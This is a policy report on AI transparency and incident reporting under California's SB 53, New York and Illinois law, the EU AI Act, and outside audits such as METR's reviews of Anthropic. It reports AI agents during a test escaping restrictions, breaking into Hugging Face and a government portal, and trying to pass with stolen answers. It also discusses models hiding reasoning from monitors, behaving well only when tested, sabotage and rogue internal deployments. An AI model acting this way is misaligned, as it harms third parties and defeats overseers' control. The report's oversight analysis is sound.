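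The annual report could also accurately list zero incidents for 2026, a year when AI agents broke into dozens of systems. Most of the definition of an incident requires death, injury or mass damage. And SB 53 doesn't require any public report on the internal-use summaries, not even a count of how many the office received.

Some of the confidential material may already have influenced policy. The Office of Emergency Services advised on the recommendations that the state published in November, but outsiders can't tell whether the office drew on companies' reports.

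### Can redaction empty the published documents?

A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years.

Two weeks before Newsom signed the bill, Hattingh (2025) argued in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that such clauses could leave the public with documents that explain nothing. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it private and its secrecy is commercially valuable, including test procedures, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a model has a particular ability. If rivals could copy a company's efficient new safety test from the basic idea alone, the company could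 legally remove the whole description. Because nobody reviews trade secret claims, companies can also make weak ones to avoid embarrassment.

Hattingh is right about test methods, but the argument is weaker for results. Once a model is on sale, customers and government institutes can measure what it does, so the company would struggle to show that its abilities are secret. That doesn't apply to a model that never leaves the company, but SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for such a model.

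The state also has a way to challenge redactions. The law allows only necessary ones, so a document with unnecessary redactions arguably violates it, and the attorney general could sue. The company must keep the full text, but the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem from the redacted version alone. California's law doesn't give state officials a right to ask for the unredacted text, though Hattingh noted that the bills then pending in New York and Illinois did.

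A company can also avoid redaction by writing less. SB 53 requires "summaries" of risk assessments, so a developer whose model had taken over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts could write only that the model had shown improved cyber skills. Because the developer had redacted nothing, it would not have to explain the omission. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would stop the company from calling the result reassuring, but it doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs.

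Hattingh proposes barring companies from claiming trade secrecy for information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting the attorney general contest redactions. Delay could make these changes harder if companies come to expect secrecy. US courts treat trade secrets as property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted later without one. In 2002 an appeals court blocked publication of tobacco ingredients because the companies had long been allowed to expect secrecy, even though no state had explicitly promised it.

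The same problem could affect the confidential reports, which developers now send under a statute that exempts them from disclosure. If California later opened old reports, companies could argue that it had broken a promise. A rule that opened reports after a fixed period would therefore be safest if it applied only to those submitted after it took effect.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

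SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena compared them with the Hugging Face breach.

| Kind of incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of or tampering with them, that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | No, the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
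| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

To count as the last kind, the breach has to meet several conditions. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have been using every available means to finish the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

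The incident happened during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI did not design it to make the agents attack a real company, so this condition is arguably met.

The hardest condition is materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents showed that they could carry out a complex attack without human help, and a more capable model might one day do the same to a power grid. But almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, and the actual breach fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the breach.

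The deadline is also unclear because SB 53 doesn't define "discover". If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it realised its agents were probably responsible, a report was due by 4 August. If it should have realised this on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken control of its software store, the report was due by 20 July. Either way, the report would have added little, because OpenAI's public notice of 21 July already covered most of the required items.

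A duty to report would have mattered more in the case of the Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI had documented that intrusion by 12 August, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But that intrusion doesn't fit the definition any better. Even if it did, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, and foreign governments aren't on the list of bodies the office may send a report to.

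Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the OpenAI hack. OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. Monitoring would help OpenAI notice such incidents, but the state would learn of them only if the law also required a report.

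In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to what companies must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' recommendations, released on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and baseline safety standards set by the state, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law.

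Arnold and Llerena want companies to report whatever would most change officials' understanding of the risks, rather than focus on harm. Examples include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. This would certainly have covered Hugging Face. It could also cover many of the tens of thousands of minor incidents that developers have recorded, so Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise reports and give them more time to report all but the most severe events.

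CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that the attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, after the series of incidents. Officials can use this older tool to demand far more than the four items in an incident report, but only once they know that something has happened.

### Models that stay inside the company

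The split is clearest when a company uses a model internally. Suppose a company starts using a new model for its own research on 1 March and releases it on 1 August. Its published framework explains in general how it manages the risks of internal use. The office should receive a summary of any risk assessment by about 1 June, but the public gets no report on the model itself until August. If the company never releases the model, the public may never get one.

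The company can also give the office very little information, because it has to summarise "any assessment" but the law sets no minimum for what an assessment must contain. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule gives companies an incentive to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The ban on misleading statements isn't limited to public ones, so it appears to cover these summaries, but only the office could notice a false one.

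In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues list what a company should disclose about these models. The table sorts the main items by audience.

| Item | For the public | For regulators or vetted third parties | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skill | The scores | Nothing extra | Companies already publish such scores at release |
| Which model family it belongs to | The answer, after a short delay | The answer at once | It can reveal a new training run |
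| Share of computing power used in-house | A normalised figure or summary | Raw figures | Raw figures reveal strategy and could speed up a race |
| What the model is used for | General tasks, such as coding | Its exact place in the training process, and how long it works unsupervised | Details reveal valuable working methods |
| How the company trains it to behave well | A description | Nothing extra | This rarely exposes a specific weakness |
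| Monitoring and other safeguards | A general or redacted account | Full documents, including security-critical details | Details could help attackers, or a misaligned model |
| Rules for staff | A general account | Which employees have access, and details of audits | Details are sensitive and may be embarrassing |

They don't clearly assign every item to public or confidential reports. For example, they want companies to disclose what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and rank this among the four most useful disclosures for their cost. But they don't say whether the public should get the figure. They leave the final choice to companies until the risks of publishing each item are clearer.

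They expect most companies to report honestly, because a false claim would leave a written record that could later be used against the company. This argument is less convincing when the record is confidential, since whoever uncovers the truth may never see the original claim. They accept that outsiders can't verify a report without access to the models, and want future work to strengthen outside oversight.

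Under their scheme, the public would still learn much more about internal use than it does under SB 53. They suggest that companies write the public version by redacting the confidential summaries they already have to produce, which would take little extra work. They also want a new report after any significant change, or every 90 days if nothing has changed. In the example above, people outside the company would have a general account of the model by the end of May.

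### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, according to Arnold and Llerena. The uncertainty about Hugging Face therefore exists in all three states, and a company that decides it has nothing to report in California will probably decide the same in New York and Illinois.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and frameworks that explain how the company handles those risks.

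Illinois goes further than California by requiring outside audits, but it has a similar weakness on secrecy. Arnold and Llerena use Illinois as their example of how information about internal use does little good when it is "locked away in a state agency". A state that learns of a danger to national security may lack both the staff to assess it and the authority to respond, so it needs a clear legal way to tell the federal government.

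### Employees as a check

Since a developer writes its own confidential reports, its employees are best placed to notice an omission. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to hide a critical safety incident, and for a large developer to ignore its own framework or mislead people about it. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a company has done one of these things can report it to the government, and California's general whistleblower law prohibits the company from retaliating. This closes part of the gap in whistleblower protection that Bommasani and colleagues identified.

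Fewer people are protected when they report dangers that break no law. Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, is protected when reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. LawAI says the definition could cover a few members of the safety team, or a large share of the staff if it includes everyone who works on information security. The definition leaves out outside evaluators and contractors, who often do safety testing.

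If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The state's fine is only $10,000 per violation, so the threat of a lawsuit probably deters companies more. Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, update them monthly, and show the disclosures to directors every quarter.

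Confidential reports make it harder for employees to act as a check, because an employee who knows about an incident may not know whether the company has reported it. LawAI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, to avoid needless complaints. But an OpenAI employee who learned of the Hugging Face breach in July would also have had to judge whether it met the definition, which specialist lawyers couldn't settle.

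Employees can take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect those who go to the press, even in an emergency. Their reports are also exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports, again anonymised. A whistleblower can correct what the state knows, but the public may find out only if the attorney general sues the company.

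## The European Union's confidential model reports

Under the European Union's AI Act and the code that accompanies it, the developer of a powerful model sends the European Commission's AI Office a full report on the model's dangers, with almost nothing removed, and the public may get a summary. California's officials receive far less, only a short notice when something goes badly wrong and brief summaries of the risks from internal use.

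### What the AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation on how it built and tested the model. It must also give other companies the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The AI Office sees the technical documentation only if it asks, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. The training-data summary is the only one of these documents that the AI Act requires every such company to publish.

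The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't require them to publish the results.

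*Article 78* of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. It makes an exception for cases listed in the EU's trade secrets law, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Officials may ask only for information they strictly need. The article's last paragraph lets the Commission share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. Britain's AISI might not qualify, because it has no regulatory powers.

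On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can now demand information, get access to a model and evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can take a model off the European market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. Lawfare gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 of the Act as adopted sets the 3% limit for those offences too.

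### What goes into a model report

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, provides more. Signing the code is voluntary and following it doesn't prove compliance with the Act, but the Commission prefers that companies use it. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Markus Anderljung, one of the chapter's vice-chairs, also co-wrote Kolt and colleagues' scheme for sending test results to governments and experts, and the chapter takes a similar approach.

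A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. Then, for each model, it writes a report containing:

- a description of the model, its training and its uses, including any use in developing or overseeing other models
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, its margin of safety, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
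- the results of all tests relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the company ran and scored them
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each of those tests
- the safeguards and security measures
- any reports by independent outside evaluators, or the company's justification for not using any

The samples would give the regulator transcripts, which AISI left out of its post on Claude Mythos Preview. If a developer ran the same simulated attack and its model also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, five randomly chosen transcripts would miss all three successes about 8% of the time. The code therefore also requires developers to provide any transcript that materially affects how the risk should be understood, and the AI Office can ask for more random samples.

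The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver it up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version straight away. The interim version contains the reasons for going ahead but not the full test results. If a model were released on 1 September, the AI Office might therefore not see the full results until 22 September. The company doesn't need approval to release the model, so even an on-time report may reach the AI Office on the day of release.

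The company must update the report if it has reason to think its case for safety no longer holds. For its most capable models it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the company is about to release a better one.

The code lets a company redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law forbids it to share the material. An American developer, for example, might have to leave out what it learned from the classified US benchmarking process.

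| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request | Nothing required |
| Training-data summary | When the company publishes it | The summary |
| Safety framework | Within five business days of approval | A summary, under the condition below |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later | A summary, under the condition below |
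| Serious-incident report | Two to 15 days after the company learns of its model's role | Nothing required |

This system mostly doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, because the report is due when a model goes on the market. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code requires companies to describe internal use but doesn't specify what the description should contain. California's regular summaries at least cover internal models.

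### When the public gets a summary

Under the code, a signatory publishes a summary of its framework and model reports only if, and to the extent that, this is "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It may remove anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards, along with sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must still describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms.

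The condition leaves the company a lot of discretion because the code doesn't specify whose need for the information counts. A company could argue that publication isn't necessary because the AI Office has the full report and can assess the risk. A hospital that wants to know whether attackers could use the model against it would disagree. The AI Office might disagree too, and could tell the company that its reading was wrong. But the company decides first, and outsiders might not hear about any dispute.

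The code also excuses companies from publishing a report on a "similarly safe or safer" model, roughly one that scores no higher than an already assessed model on relevant tests and has no known difference that would make it riskier. The exemption suits small or cheap versions of existing models. It shouldn't cover a developer's most capable new model, which will usually outscore its predecessors.

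It's hard to tell how much the condition has added to what companies publish. OpenAI wrote its public *Frontier Governance Framework* partly for European law, and METR (2025) published a template based on the chapter for other companies to adapt. For individual models, the closest equivalent to a summary is the system card, which developers were already publishing before the code existed. California's law now requires large developers to publish both kinds of document, and Europeans can read them online too. Europeans therefore have a firmer guarantee of public information about the biggest American companies' models from California's law than from their own.

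Most of those companies have signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

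### Incidents

The code sets specific deadlines for the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports must cover the chain of events, the damage, the response and the root cause, which is much more than the four items California requires.

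Under the five-day rule, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because it identified its own role on 20 July. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew. If so, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of identifying its role. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report.

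In a related incident, OpenAI's agents reportedly used RubyGems, a public store of software packages, to communicate before they broke into Hugging Face. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats this as a failure to follow the rules, though it notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

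It's also disputed whether the Act covers incidents during testing. According to the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as deliberate testing outside a laboratory or simulation, which doesn't fit an accidental escape very well. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*, four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that the exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replies that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks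 OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that future incidents may fall outside the law.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it wrote to developers of general-purpose models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it had sent safety questions to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20 companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The AI Office also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

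Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that these letters were titled "Simple request for information", although some commentators described them as binding. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers aren't good enough.

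A good model report should already answer most of these questions, so the reports the AI Office had received may have lacked detail, or some of the ten companies may never have sent one. Virkkunen said only that the Commission hadn't written to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some.

The Commission at first refused to name the companies it had written to. In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that Chinese companies were also on the list, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions.

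This may not have been a new step. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which summarises the Euronews report, the Commission found the companies' voluntary answers inadequate and wanted information on security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The August letters covered the same subjects. The Commission hadn't said whether its requests to the two companies were simple or formal, and it had announced no finding that either had broken the law.

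### Could a citizen get a copy?

Under a 2001 EU regulation, any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for a document it holds, including one that a company wrote. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. It usually consults the company first, but the company has no veto. If the Commission refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue.

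The Commission would have three good grounds for refusing a request for a model report. It must refuse if release would undermine public security, and no public interest can outweigh that. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in release. A general appeal to transparency usually doesn't meet that test.

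The main legal question is whether the Commission would have to go through the report page by page. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission can presume its whole file in a state aid investigation is confidential, and the Court later extended this presumption to merger and cartel cases. If it also covered model reports, a requester would probably get nothing.

A case about medicines is a more hopeful precedent for disclosure. In January 2020, in a case brought by the drug company PTC Therapeutics, the Court let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report with some passages removed. The Court refused to presume that such reports are confidential. A company has to show how the release of particular passages would harm it. Like a clinical study report, a model report contains a company's own tests of its product and is sent to a regulator. But the agency had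 a policy of publishing such data, whereas the AI Act has a secrecy article and the code expects the public to get only a summary. The Commission would probably succeed in withholding the transcripts and details of safeguards, but have a weaker case for withholding test scores close to those in a published system card.

It is unclear whether anyone has asked the Commission for a model report. Even a refusal could be useful if, like the American list of withheld records, it showed how many reports the Commission holds.

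### Does a regulator with powers need the public?

Publicity is one of the few ways to put pressure on a company that ignores AISI or the American testing centre, but the Commission can fine a company or take its model off the market. Publication is therefore less important for making companies behave well when the body receiving their confidential reports has enforcement powers.

The design also addresses some weaknesses in California's law. Because the AI Office holds the full text, it can compare a company's public summary with the original and notice misleading omissions, which California's attorney general can't easily do. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) connects the Act to *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a credit-scoring case in which the Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to an authority or court,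 which then decides what to disclose. If the same rule applied to model reports, an official rather than the company would make the final decision on redactions.

All of this depends on the Commission using its powers, and citizens can see very little of how it uses them. Regnier told AFP that the rules had already made developers hand over information, but gave no details. When journalists asked about particular models in September, the Commission wouldn't comment, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Because a journalist asked, the public learned that OpenAI hadn't reported the RubyGems incident.

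The Commission has reasons to hesitate. After it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Benifei says the AI Office, with about 125 staff, has far too few people. If the Commission dropped a case, outsiders wouldn't be able to tell whether it had given in to pressure or found nothing wrong, as with the American review. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By mid-October the Commission had not fined any developer of a general-purpose model.

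Companies have more recourse to the EU courts than citizens do. A company can appeal a Commission fine, and the judgment will be public. Someone who thinks the Commission has ignored an alarming report generally can't sue, because EU law lets individuals challenge inaction only when the missing decision would have concerned them directly. They can complain to the European Ombudsman, but its findings aren't binding.

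The Act allows some people besides the AI Office's own staff to scrutinize models. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build on a model can file complaints. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. But the scientists must keep what they learn confidential, so they cannot tell the public if the AI Office ignores their warning.

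The Commission could let the public check its oversight without publishing any model reports. The Act already requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If the list also gave the date each report arrived and whether the AI Office had evaluated the model itself, readers could see which developers were late and how often the office relied on the developers' own accounts.

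## Outside reviewers who read the full report and publish a verdict

Unlike the scientists who advise the EU's AI Office, some outside reviewers are allowed to publish their opinion of the confidential material they read. METR has written more of these reviews than anyone else, mostly for Anthropic.

### The 2025 review of Anthropic

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that the company's latest models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. By sabotage they meant harmful actions a model takes by itself, such as corrupting safety research or tampering with its successor's training data, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for duties it might take on later under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

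METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out the same day, about ten weeks after METR received a draft. Anthropic gave METR:

- the unredacted report, and an internal review of it by another Anthropic team
- sample data from tests of how the models behave
- the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a higher danger threshold for autonomy
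- written and spoken answers to METR's questions

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, which led to METR's most useful discovery. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

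Anthropic's redactions covered how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how those models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, and agreed that the redactions protected commercial secrets or prevented misuse. It identified only one group of redactions that affected its own judgement. These concerned the computing power used for Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and its update, Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that METR had seen this information.

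Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR said both sides understood the review as a check for leaks. That understanding was informal, however, and a company facing a worse verdict might have interpreted the agreement differently.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but listed three significant disagreements and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. METR worried most that Opus 4 could pursue bad goals without writing them down, or recognise a test and behave well until it ended. Either would weaken the tests Anthropic relied on. The model's limited abilities gave METR some reassurance, but later models are less limited.

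METR had to take much of the evidence on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. It had planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to catch any misstatements, but had done only one interview when it published. A company determined to deceive METR could probably have done so.

### The reviews of 2026

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy made risk reports a regular duty. By 20 October 2026, when it published its review of the company's August report, METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports four times in less than a year.

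The March review covered the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR five passages that it had cut from the public version, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions answers to more than two dozen questions. As before, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and doubted that the behavioural tests would catch a model that knew it was being tested. It also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed.

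METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use doesn't exist before a release, when a verdict would be most useful, and it never exists for a model that stays inside the company.

The May review was the least favourable. METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. In both March and May, METR published one review of the original text and another of Anthropic's revision, so readers could see what the company had changed in response.

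METR also tried a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

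None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked its private report and left.

### What makes a verdict credible

After leaving OpenAI, where he was a policy researcher, Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of work, helped write the paper and so have an interest in its case for more auditing.

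| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Tests of one system, some internal documents and the company's word | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Internal records, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | Hidden models and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
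| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to every model, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. METR's 2025 review falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It took months and drew on internal documents, but it relied heavily on the company's statements.

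A level describes the strength of the evidence, but readers also need to know what the reviewer looked for. Brundage and colleagues want a contract to set the scope and the auditor to list anything left out and why. The auditor should still be free to widen the scope if a new problem appears. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count this against it, as financial auditors do.

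A reviewer's right to publish disagreement means little if the company can remove the evidence for it. In its 2025 review, METR addressed this by stating which redactions affected its judgement. In the four-company report, METR noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some colourful supporting details were removed without a note. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration and giving the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

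Payment is harder to fix. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Other reviewers need income from clients. In financial auditing, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees is often considered a threat to the firm's independence, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor might struggle to keep each client below that share. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that don't depend on the audited company.

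### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control".

Earlier in the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly seeking more control over the reviews. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

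Anthropic announced its terms with METR ten days later. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what the company cut.

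Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR also works with other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

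METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the study is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own behavioural tests, and a longer study is planned for 2027.

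The fourth organisation, Goodfire, builds tools for examining the inner workings of models. It will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and fix problems, which looks more like consulting than auditing.

The access falls short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and that none will check whether the company follows its safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can choose which staff some assessors speak to.

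Staff may be cautious even when they have permission to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two also said that OpenAI's staff were afraid to engage with outsiders, which OpenAI disputed.

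### Audits by law and by pledge

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits of large developers, so a company could no longer quietly abandon an audit when it disliked the result. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors, which could help customers and officials check who carried out an audit.

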